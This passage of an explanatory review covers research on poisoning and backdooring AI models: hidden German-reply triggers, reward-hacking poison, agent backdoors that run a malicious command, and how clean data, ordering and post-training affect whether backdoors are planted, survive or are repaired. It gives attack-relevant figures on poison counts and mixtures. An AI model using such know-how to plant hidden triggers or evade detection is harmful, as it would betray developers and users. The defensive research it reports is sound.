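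They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists, asked it everyday questions and counted the German replies. After ten passes over 5,000 poison samples alone, the model never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000 samples, it answered him in German 72% of the time at the end of training, averaged over three runs. It still never answered users with other names in German.

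The larger dataset also meant about twenty times as many training steps, which might have explained the result. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained a model on the 5,000 poison samples alone for the same 8,210 steps, and it still gave no German replies. Even training on 100,000 poison samples without clean data, for nearly as many steps, produced at most 4% German replies, and these were about as common for names the model had never seen in training. The researchers didn't repeat this control for mixtures with less clean data.

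The trigger names were essential. Removing them from every sample lowered the rate to 0% in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

The effect also appeared with poison unrelated to number lists. In one experiment, Michael asked for a bird species in 600 poison samples and got an obsolete name from a 19th-century book. In the clean samples, other users asked the same question and got current names. Clarke and colleagues then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as energy or immigration, and another language model judged whether it answered like someone from the 19th century. For Michael, the rate of such answers was 8.1% without clean data and 71.9% with 20,000 clean samples.

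These rates are probably too high. In similar runs on the smaller model Gemma-3-4b-it, a person checked 220 replies that the judge had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. The rest mostly contained archaic fragments, though these too appeared only for Michael.

Another experiment used reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing it well. One poison sample answered a request for a definition with a string of keywords, because the grader would count keywords. Every poison sample included an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean samples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. When all 970 training samples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's replies to general questions were misaligned under the grading-script instruction, compared with 4.3% before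 training. When 194 samples were poisoned and 776 were clean, 15.7% of the replies were misaligned. The rate more than doubled although there were 80% fewer poison samples, and every run took the same number of training steps.

The last replication used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested it on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, a combination it had not seen in training. The network classified 9.8% of these images as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%, even though the number of training steps was again fixed and the network therefore saw each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38. Adding 9,000 more images of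 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead gave a rate of only 6.2%, so the amount of added data alone doesn't explain the increase.

On the digits 0 to 4 themselves, the network classified nearly all the patched images as 7 even without clean images in training, but it also classified 83.5% of the unpatched ones as 7. For these digits, adding clean data only made the behaviour depend on the patch.

### Neither the count nor the fraction is enough

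The number-list runs include two comparisons that separate the poison count from the poison fraction. The rates below are the highest that each run reached during training, averaged where there were several runs:

| Model | Poison samples | Clean samples | Poison fraction | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 86.7% |
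| Gemma-3-4b-it | 750 | 29,250 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 2,500 | 97,500 | 2.5% | 92.0% |

The two Qwen rows have the same number of poisoned samples and the two Gemma rows have the same poisoned fraction, yet in each pair one attack fails and the other succeeds. The last row comes from a single run, and the larger Gemma set also took more training steps, but the gap is very wide.

Clarke and colleagues also fixed the Qwen training set at 30,000 samples and varied the mixture. The model gave no German replies when all the samples were clean or all were poisoned, and the rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. A second, independent set of runs gave only 36.7% at that fraction and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the optimum is approximate. It also changes with the training setup. When the model saw a million different samples once each, it answered in German most often at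 fractions anywhere from about 2% to 50%.

The attack also needs a minimum number of poison samples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poison samples had no effect on Qwen, while 500 gave an average best rate of 21.3% and 1,500 gave 78%. The result at 500 is uncertain because in two other sets of runs with the same numbers, one run reached 30%, one reached 6% and three stayed at 0%.

With so few poison samples, too much clean data weakened the attack again. With 500 poison samples, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The drop came at about the point where a batch of 128 samples held fewer than one poison sample on average. Results with other batch sizes fit this pattern. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor never appeared with batches of 16, 32 or 64, but it appeared clearly in two of three runs with batches of 256.

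The attack can work with less than one poison sample per batch, though. It still worked with 1,500 poison samples and 400,000 clean lists, an average of about half a poison sample per batch. The gibberish backdoor in pretraining also worked with its poison documents spread far more thinly. Those documents showed the unwanted behaviour explicitly, whereas each poisoned number list only hints at it faintly, which may be why the lists need to appear closer together in training.

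### How clean samples point to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues propose that the poison alone is ambiguous, because every poison sample contains both the number task and the name Michael, and the trait could go with either. Training tends to find the solution that changes the model least. The task takes up nearly the whole sample and the name only a word, so a small change in how the model handles number lists is enough to fit the data. That change hardly shows in ordinary conversation, which contains no number lists. When clean lists are added, the same task also appears without the trait. Tying the trait to the task then causes errors, so training ties it to the name instead.

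They express this as a ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship while penalising large coefficients. Let the full trait have size 1. Training splits it into a part x tied to the task and a part L tied to the trigger, and chooses both to minimise

n_p(1 − x − L)² + (a + q·n_c)x² + cL².

Here n_p is the number of poison samples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The penalty for moving away from the original model has the same effect as adding samples that don't show the trait. The constant a is the number of these added samples that contain only the task, and c is the number that contain only the trigger. Because the task is the much larger feature, a is much smaller than c.

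Setting both derivatives to zero gives n_p(1 − x − L) = (a + q·n_c)x = cL, and solving for L gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is also the share of the trait that the model should show in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present, because the task is then absent. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with perfectly matched clean data (q = 1), 5,000 poison samples alone give

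L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

With 100,000 clean samples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to about 0.76. Other amounts give:

| Clean samples | L with 500 poison samples | L with 5,000 poison samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Most of the increase in the poison's effect comes from the first 10,000 clean samples. After that, the number of poison samples, n_p, limits the effect to 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.25 for 500 poison samples and 0.77 for 5,000. The two-weight model gives the same limit, with 1/(2C) in place of c, but it applies only when clean data is plentiful. The regression also covers smaller amounts of clean data.

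The formula implies that the required number of poison samples can fall as the dataset grows. Suppose the attacker needs L to reach 0.5. With the same constants, no amount of poison achieves this until there are more than 1,450 clean samples. The attacker needs about 5,600 poison samples when there are 2,000 clean samples, about 2,100 when there are 5,000, and about 1,500 when there are 100,000. If the required count is written as k ∝ N^β, β is negative at first and then approaches zero.

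### How well the explanation fits

Measurements inside two of the trained models support this explanation. Clarke and colleagues recorded how the model's internal values change when it is told to answer in German, then checked how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's values in that direction. The model trained on 100,000 poison samples alone had shifted slightly, both for Michael and for other names. The model trained on 5,000 of those samples and 100,000 clean lists had shifted about six times as far for Michael, and hardly at all for other names.

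The formula fits the details less well. It predicts that the effect should peak at 50% poison when the training set has a fixed size and the clean data is perfectly matched. A peak at 30% would imply a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean requests that differed from the poisoned ones only in the name.

It also predicts that poison alone can never work, because without clean data L stays below a/(a + c), or about 0.03. But Gemma-3-4b-it did give German replies to Michael after training on poison alone. Its average best rate was 26% with 50,000 samples, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. For this model, clean data was therefore necessary for the poison to work only when there were between a few thousand and about 50,000 poison samples.

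The formula leaves out some effects of the training method. Gemma never learned to answer in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the usual method, which adapts the step size for each weight. The formula also leaves out batches, so it can't explain why poison fails when it makes up a very small share of the training data.

### Which clean data helps

Clean samples have to resemble the poison to strengthen it. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate of German replies from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the bird experiment, the most effective clean samples gave the modern names of the same birds whose archaic names appeared in the poison, and general instructions had no effect.

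In the reward-hacking experiment, clean data didn't have to match the poison as closely to strengthen it. The misalignment rate was 6.7% with poison alone, 9.7% with a common set of general instructions added, and 15.7% with closely matched clean data added. Adding a set of maths problems didn't raise the rate. The poisoned tasks were themselves short everyday requests, such as writing a poem, so the general instructions may have been similar enough to them to provide some contrast.

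Clean data can also weaken subliminal poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which used subliminal signals for an attack, found that mixing in clean data could reduce the attack's success, although a defender would need enough data they could trust. Clarke and colleagues point out that the paper's main results came from training sets made up entirely of poison, so the attack did not need clean samples to work.

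Their own experiment with risky financial advice gave a similar result. The advice was openly bad, and training on 1,500 samples without a trigger made 19–25% of Qwen's replies to general questions misaligned. When they added a trigger to the bad advice and mixed in 30,000 clean samples without it, the misalignment remained on prompts with the trigger and disappeared on the rest. They found no amount of this poison that worked only when clean data was added. Clean data may therefore strengthen only poison that conveys its lesson weakly or indirectly.

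Apart from the digit classifier, all this evidence comes from two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and from data that Clarke and colleagues built for the purpose. Nearly all the runs used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs, but in six of them it later completely stopped doing so. They didn't test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

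## Dilution by later training on fresh clean data

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data mixed in with the poison can leave a trigger backdoor intact or even strengthen it. When the clean data comes after the poison, no new poisoned samples reinforce the planted behaviour, so the model can forget it, though often slowly.

### The same clean data in a different order

Souly and colleagues tested two orderings of the fine-tuning data on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. With the poisoned samples scattered at random through the dataset, a hundredfold increase in clean examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. They then moved all the harmful requests, both the poisoned ones and the ones answered with refusals, to the start of fine-tuning. After about 100,000 ordinary instructions that followed, the success rate was close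 to zero, however many poisoned samples were used.

The ordinary instructions removed the backdoor when they came last in training, even though they contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests and so never contradicted it.

Poison at the end of fine-tuning worked well if there were at least 100 samples. Twenty were too few, even though 20 at the beginning planted a backdoor that the clean examples afterwards didn't completely remove. Souly and colleagues infer that training on ordinary instructions first makes the backdoor harder to plant, and they found that fewer poison samples were needed at the end when fewer clean examples came before them. They have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end also had little effect when the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, because the last steps were too small.

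Scattered poison, the likeliest arrangement in practice, was also the most successful overall.

### Forgetting something that nothing contradicts

In the two-weight model, clean samples without the trigger never change the trigger's weight t, so the model would never forget the trigger. In a large network, the weights that respond to the trigger also serve other purposes, so training on clean data keeps changing them.

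A small addition to the two-weight model allows for this. Suppose each poison sample closes a fraction η of the gap between t and 2, and the clean samples between two poison samples then shrink t by a fraction f. In a long run, the value of t just after each poison sample settles at

t = 2η / (1 − (1 − η)(1 − f)).

The planted behaviour appears when t is above 1, which requires

f < η / (1 − η).

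For small η, this means that the model must forget a smaller fraction between two poison samples than it learns from one. If each clean sample erases a tiny fraction δ, then f is about δN/k for k poison samples among N clean ones, and the attacker needs

k/N > δ/η.

That is a share, even though no clean sample contains the trigger. With η = 0.01, the attacker needs about 69 poison samples when there is no forgetting. If δ is one in 100 million, the required share is one in a million, which only matters once there are around 69 million clean samples. The attack seems to need a constant number of poison samples until the dataset reaches that size, after which the number grows with the dataset. If such a change exists, it probably occurs when poison documents are further apart than the billion tokens between them in the largest pretraining runs.

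Weight decay gives a rough idea of how uneven forgetting can be. Hu and colleagues pretrained their agent models with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 over about 122,000 steps. Each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the product of the two settings. Without later renewal, a weight would keep about 0.2% of its size if learned at the very start, 31% if learned at the midpoint, and 98% if learned nine-tenths of the way through. This calculation ignores every other cause of forgetting, and the fact that the model learns less from late poison because the steps are smaller, but it suggests that the last exposures matter a great deal.

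If k poisoned documents are scattered at random through N training tokens, the last one is followed by N/(k + 1) tokens on average. That is about 1 billion tokens for 250 documents in a 260-billion-token run, and 130 billion, or half the run, for a single document. Training therefore reinforces a backdoor built from hundreds of documents until near the end, while the effect of a document seen only once has much longer to fade.

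Research on memorisation has found similar effects. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some texts appeared once and others up to 256 times, in datasets of 100 or 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger dataset memorised the same text less well. In six further models, they inserted the texts during different phases of training and found that a model could forget a text if later training didn't include it. They recommend enlarging the dataset and placing sensitive material early in training.

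Some of what looks like dilution by quantity could be forgetting, because a text that appears once is followed by an average of 50 billion tokens in the smaller dataset and 250 billion in the larger. Reciting a passage also differs from following a trigger rule, which hundreds of different documents can teach. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned samples.

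In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saw the effects of training data both fade and persist in a single training run. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments built into the data. Right after training on a batch of text, the model predicted that text much better, but it later lost a significant part of the gain. Including four copies of some benchmark questions with their answers inflated the model's final score on those questions by only about one percentage point, while including 144 copies inflated it by 19 points. The run also included two backdoors designed by Zhang and colleagues, one to make the model produce gibberish and one to make it repeat the prompt. Their poison made up about 0.1% of the tokens, spread evenly through training, and both replications succeeded.

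### Clean pretraining after the poison

Souly and colleagues also ran two tests of forgetting during pretraining on Pythia 6.9B, using the backdoor that switches the model to German. In the first, they resumed pretraining from the halfway point and added poison until the backdoor's success rate was close to 100%. They then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the success rate declined slowly.

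How quickly a backdoor weakened depended on how much of each poisoned batch Souly and colleagues had filled with poison and how often such batches came. They propose no rule, because they compared only three arrangements and one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. All three backdoors had worked almost perfectly before the clean training began, so a success rate measured straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

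The second test used a checkpoint taken after 142,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps. The model trained on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. This time the success rate fell roughly logarithmically, by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in clean steps.

If the same pattern held over longer periods, further clean training would become a very inefficient defence. The second half of Pythia's pretraining lasts 72,000 steps. The first 1,700 cover 3.2 tenfold increases in the step count, and the other 70,300 cover only 1.6, so the later steps would remove about half as much as the first 1,700. This extrapolates far beyond 995 steps, and the learning rate was at its lowest during those steps, which probably slowed the forgetting.

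*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) planted backdoors in models that reason through internal values instead of written words, and found that their survival depended heavily on the learning rate of later clean training. After 25 passes over clean data, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. At 0.0001, its success rate dropped to 33% without weight decay, 69% with a weight decay of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1. These rates don't fall steadily as weight decay increases, so single results may not be reliable, but all three are well below 99%. Higher learning rates had also reduced the number of poison samples needed to plant a backdoor. They seem to speed up both learning and forgetting, so the amount of clean data alone isn't enough to predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

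Later clean training can also make the surviving backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. This almost stopped soon after clean training began, but the real trigger still worked some of the time. A defender testing the model with approximate triggers would therefore have been more likely to notice the backdoor before the clean training than after it.

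### Two hundred thousand clean pictures

For image generators, the evidence comes from one test of Nightshade. Shan and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker stops uploading poison after a successful attack while the developer keeps updating the model on clean data. They trained a Stable Diffusion 2 model they had poisoned with 500 samples on randomly chosen clean images. After 200,000 clean images, the model still failed to draw the poisoned concept 84% of the time, compared with less than 8% for unpoisoned models.

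Few of the 200,000 pictures would have shown the poisoned concept. About 0.1% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic contain the word "dog", which would give 200 pictures. If related words are counted too, the average concept in the study made up about 0.16% of the original training data, which would give about 330 pictures. The model was therefore trained on fewer new clean pictures of the concept than poisoned ones during this update.

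The 2% rule from the from-scratch experiments gives an idea of how many more might be needed. Under that rule, 500 optimised poisons can overcome up to 25,000 related clean pictures. The table lists how many random pictures a developer would have to add to include that many:

| Concept | Related share of pictures | Expected among 200,000 | Random pictures needed for 25,000 related ones |
|---|---|---|---|
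| alien | 0.012% | 24 | about 210 million |
| dragon | 0.104% | about 210 | about 24 million |
| average concept tested | 0.16% | about 330 | about 15 million |
| portrait | 3.28% | about 6,600 | about 760,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide. Shan and colleagues measured the 2% on a different model, with clean and poisoned pictures mixed together, and clean pictures may well have more effect when they come last. The shares also come from LAION-Aesthetic, while the new pictures came from the larger LAION-5B. But the differences between concepts should still hold, so random clean data would restore "portrait" long before "alien".

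The update contained so little data about the concept that the model could hardly relearn it, so the 84% doesn't show that image models are bad at forgetting.

### What survives post-training

Developers post-train most language models before release, so a model pretrained on poisoned data is later trained on clean data, unless the post-training data is also poisoned.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential study of persistence. According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor that persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those with hidden step-by-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues noted as a limitation that the poisoning took place after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. An outsider who can only put documents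 on the web would not have these advantages.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, then gave the models instruction training followed by preference training. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, three of the four attacks still worked after this training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, the prompt-stealing backdoor leaked text, and the false beliefs and brand preferences remained. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no consistent effect on how often they gave unsafe answers.

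The likely reason is that safety training includes many harmful requests with safe answers, which is the opposite of what this backdoor teaches. Ordinary post-training includes no examples of sensible answers after the trigger for gibberish. The trigger for harmful answers still had some effect, however, and often made the model's output incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour. A more capable model with enough poison might keep the backdoor.

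The gibberish backdoor, a simple behaviour, doesn't seem to need much more poison to survive post-training than to appear in the first place. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it clearly survived at one million poisoned tokens (0.001% of the total), but not at 100,000, the next lower amount they tried. In the later pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, planting it took somewhere between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which lies between those two amounts. The comparison is loose because the documents and models differed.

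### An agent backdoor after three stages of clean training

The gap may be much larger for complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues put their backdoored agents through a longer clean pipeline. The agents went through about 144,000 instruction examples five times, then had preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which they practised 200 command-line tasks and were rewarded for correct results.

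At the highest dose, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the backdoor was stable. The 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.0% of prompts after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The last two stages were short, so they were a fairly mild test. Reinforcement learning weakened some other backdoors. For example, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poison documents and the rare-string trigger, the rate fell from 29.4% to 20.8% during that stage.

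In the Llama experiment, by contrast, about 100,000 clean examples were enough to remove a backdoor. The learning rates were similar, at 0.00005 for Llama and a peak of 0.00004 for the agents, but the agents were trained on far more poison, about 500,000 documents spread over all of pretraining. Instruction training also taught the agents the conversation format in which the backdoor could appear. Either difference could explain why the backdoor lasted, and no experiment has tested them separately.

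Hu and colleagues also lowered the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, keeping the pretraining data at 100 billion tokens. The table again gives success rates over 32 tries:

| Poison fraction (tokens) | Poison documents | After instruction training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
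| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Each row is a single run, and the top row is the best of three. Those three runs averaged 10.5% after the final stage, so the drop between the first two rows is smaller than the table shows, though still more than tenfold. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% at the bottom is about six more prompts out of 1,000, and Hu and colleagues attribute it to chance.

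The small numbers seem to come from the poison, because models pretrained on clean data never produced the command in any test, and the poisoned models didn't produce it on the same tasks without the trigger. But such a weak backdoor would be of little use to most attackers. On a single try, it succeeded about 4% of the time at the highest dose, 0.04% at the middle one and 0.07% at the lowest.

An attacker needs enough poisoned documents for the effect to last until release, which may be far more than the number needed to plant the behaviour. Before post-training, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Only a trace of the agent backdoor remained after post-training, even with 2,500 documents. But these are different behaviours, and post-training may not be what made the 2,500 documents fail. The sweep also used only one dataset size, so it can't separate the effect of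 the poison count from that of the poison fraction.

A direct test would be to plant the same behaviour using different numbers of poisoned documents and measure it before and after identical post-training. The gibberish backdoor would suit this test because it can be measured at both stages. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training. If the models with 250 poisoned documents lost the backdoor and those with 500 kept it, the difference would show how many more documents an attacker needs for the backdoor to persist. Repeating the comparison at several dataset sizes would show whether that extra number grows with the amount of clean data.

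## Repairing a corrupted concept or trigger by clean fine-tuning

Later training on random clean data weakens a planted behaviour slowly, because so little of that data relates to the poison. A developer who knows what the poison does can instead choose data that counters it. If a poisoned model draws cats when asked for dogs, every correctly captioned picture of a dog counters the poison, so a small set of them might achieve what millions of random pictures would not. This only works if the developer knows what was corrupted. Users who ask for a dog and get a cat will notice, but a secret trigger may go undiscovered because nobody types it by accident.

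### Why a small set can be enough

In the two-weight model, the trigger's weight t is 0 in a clean model and close to 2 after heavy poisoning, and the planted behaviour appears when t is above 1. Suppose the developer trains on examples that contain the trigger and show the correct output, and that each one closes a fraction η of the gap between t and 0. Starting from t = 2, c such examples leave

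t = 2(1 − η)^c,

which falls below 1 after about 0.69/η examples. If η is 0.01, that is 69, the same number that planting the behaviour took. Extra poison doesn't raise the number, because t can't exceed 2. The size of the original dataset doesn't matter either, because the repair leaves that data out.

A developer drawing random pictures from LAION-Aesthetic would need about 69,000 to get 69 with "dog" in the caption. Random sampling would yield almost no examples of a rare trigger.

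Real image models probably need more than this. If one optimised Nightshade poison has the effect of about 50 clean pictures, as the 2% rule implies, reversing 100 poisons would take roughly 5,000 trusted pictures of the concept. That is far fewer than the 3 million or so random pictures needed to get 5,000 of an average concept. If the poison arrived in a later update, the developer may already have these pictures, because the concept's pictures from the original training data should be safe to reuse.

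### Restoring a concept in an image model

To repair a model, the developer identifies the corrupted concept, gathers trusted pairs of pictures and captions, fine-tunes the model on them, and then tests the concept, related concepts and the model's general quality. The pairs shouldn't come from the same crawl as the poison, because Nightshade's samples look like ordinary pictures of dogs with correct captions.

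The neighbours need testing because the damage spreads a long way. Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in SDXL and measured how often the model failed to draw other concepts, grouped by how far their text encodings lay from the target's:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | Failures with 100 poisons | Failures with 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
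| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models failed less than 8% of the time, so only the last row is normal. After an attack on one concept, about 70 others therefore need checking. Even this list can miss some, because related phrases can have encodings that lie far apart, and poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled prompts that named the fantasy artist Michael Whelan.

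An automatic classifier isn't enough for the test. Some of the pictures it accepted as dogs had six legs, and after 50 poisons, people rated 20% of the accepted pictures as usable. The result can also depend on the random noise from which each picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of removing unwanted concepts from image models, warns that a prompt can look safe in one test and still produce the removed concept when the starting noise is different.

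The closest experiment to a concept repair is part of an attack. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 versions of a hateful meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat". The model then generated the meme for "cat" and similar pictures for "dog", "airplane" and "truck". Overall image quality also fell, with the FID rising from 40.4 to 91.9.

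Adding one ordinary picture of a dog to the 20 poison samples made the model produce pictures of dogs again. Airplanes and trucks also recovered, and the FID fell to 49.4. The researchers call this sanitizing. With three other memes, the sanitized model's FID was within about 2 points of the original model's. The choice of picture mattered more than the number. When the researchers used ten pictures of a cartoon car instead of the one dog, "dog" still produced pictures that were 80% similar to the meme, close to the 81% for "cat".

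In all of these runs, though, "cat" stayed poisoned. The attacker adds the dog picture during the poisoning so that the model's owner won't notice damage to other prompts. The experiment suggests that repairs spread to neighbouring concepts much as poison does, but it doesn't show how many clean cat pictures it would take to restore "cat".

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a car from an animated film. The model learned to draw the car but continued to produce the meme. Its "cat" pictures were over 75% similar to the meme, compared with about 81% in the same kind of attack without the extra training. The drop may be larger than it looks, since even a clean model's cats and trucks are about 60% similar on this scale. The researchers recommend the targeted repair described here, fine-tuning on the affected prompt with clean pictures once users have reported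 it, but they didn't test it.

More recent repair studies on image models mostly deal with triggers. In *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025), a trigger in the prompt added a patch to the corner of the picture or turned the whole picture black and white. The researchers removed these backdoors with knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They fine-tuned the model to reverse the backdoor only as a qualitative baseline. No one seems to have tested clean fine-tuning on a concept poisoned by Nightshade yet. A simple test would be to poison a model with 500 samples, then fine-tune copies of it on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trusted pictures of the concept.

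### A hundred corrective examples

Souly and colleagues tested this more directly in language models. They took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German after a trigger, one from 90 poison samples and the other from 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. They then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers, which they call simulated alignment. Between 50 and 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate sharply, and with at least 100 it was below 30%.

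Planting this backdoor had taken 50 to 90 samples, about as many as the repair needed. That matches the two-weight model, but partly by coincidence. The corrective examples didn't contain the trigger, so in the two-weight model they would have left t unchanged. They probably worked by making the language model less likely to answer in German at all, even when German would be natural, so that the trigger had less to activate.

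A defender who knows what a backdoor makes the model do can therefore weaken it without knowing its trigger. As a side effect, the repaired model has also learned to answer German speakers in English. Souly and colleagues used German only as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, which a developer would want to suppress everywhere.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 of the same kind of examples worked even better on Pythia 6.9B, which was poisoned during pretraining. It brought the attack's success rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training on 52,000 samples. The success rate of Llama's backdoor also fell to nearly zero, but only after training on about 100,000 ordinary instructions. The models and behaviours differ, so the fiftyfold gap only roughly indicates how many fewer examples targeted fine-tuning needs.

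Souly and colleagues suspect that the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trains only a small set of weights, which would confine the backdoor to those weights. They also note that, in earlier work, fine-tuning on harmless examples could be ineffective for large models.

### When nobody knows the trigger

A real defender may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. One option is to guess the behaviour and train against it. Safety training in effect does this for harmful answers, but developers are unlikely to think of training a model specifically not to write gibberish, or not to run one particular command.

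A defender can also reconstruct the trigger. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), the defender searches for a small change to the input picture that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger. The defender then adds this change to clean pictures and fine-tunes the model to label them correctly, so each example contradicts the backdoor. For every attack tested, this brought the attack's success rate below 10%, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed within one percentage point of the original. The method requires access to the model's weights and a small labelled clean dataset. Reconstructing a text trigger is harder, because a program can adjust a picture gradually but has to choose words one by one. Triggers that combine many strings, like Kaneko's, are even harder to reconstruct.

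*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes a third approach, in which the defender plants backdoors in the model and then trains it to unlearn them. The researchers found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others, including ones the defender doesn't know about. The method's weakness, they note, is that an attacker could design a backdoor that changes the model's internal values very differently from the ones defenders usually plant.

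Defences that work on one image generator don't always work on another either. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) notes that several earlier defences look for triggers in the starting noise, so they don't suit models whose trigger is in the text prompt.

### How much clean data the defender has

Repair can also damage a healthy model, especially when clean data is scarce. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured this on image classifiers by applying the same repair to a poisoned model and to a twin without the backdoor. Any accuracy the twin loses is due to the repair itself.

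One of the repairs was fine-pruning, which removes suspicious neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. It lowered the twin's accuracy by 3.79 percentage points when 1% of the training data, about 500 pictures, was available as clean data, and by 0.28 points when all of the training data was available. A defender who applies the repair without confirming a backdoor loses this accuracy even if the model turns out to be clean.

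Clean data that misses the trigger may not remove the backdoor at all. On a standard benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning removed a simple patch backdoor in all 11 runs, but against four other attacks, it and two related methods succeeded in only one of 69 cases. The three methods removed the patch backdoor in all 33 cases when the learning rate had fallen during the poisoned model's original training, but in 15 of 33 when it had stayed constant.

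The earlier repair papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed mostly gave the defender clean data equal to 1–10% of the training set. Like the old poisoning percentages, these are hard to apply to large generators. Five percent of 600 million pictures is 30 million, too many to check by hand. A defender who knows the target probably needs a certain number of examples about it, plus enough varied data to preserve the model's other abilities. Nothing in the theory suggests that this amount must grow in proportion to the original dataset, but no experiment here tested this by varying the dataset's size.

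### Going back to an older version

Shan and colleagues are less hopeful about repair. They write that developers of a poisoned model have "few alternatives beyond regressing to an older model version", because methods for unlearning particular training data are impractical for large generators. The language-model results suggest that this is too pessimistic for a single known behaviour. A repair only has to correct the model's output, which doesn't require tracing or removing the influence of each poisoned sample.

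An important advantage of rollback is that it removes damage nobody has found yet. It also loses fairly little data when the poison arrived in a small update. In Shan and colleagues' tests, rollback would have discarded only the last 100,000 pictures. If attackers had poisoned 250 concepts in that update, discarding it would probably have been easier than collecting trusted pictures for each concept and its neighbours.

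Returning to an earlier version of the model works badly when the poison is scattered through pretraining. In the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poison documents, the gibberish backdoor appeared 40–50% of the way through, so going back to a version from before that point would discard at least half of the training. That version would also have been trained on nearly enough poison already, so a few dozen more poison documents might create the backdoor.

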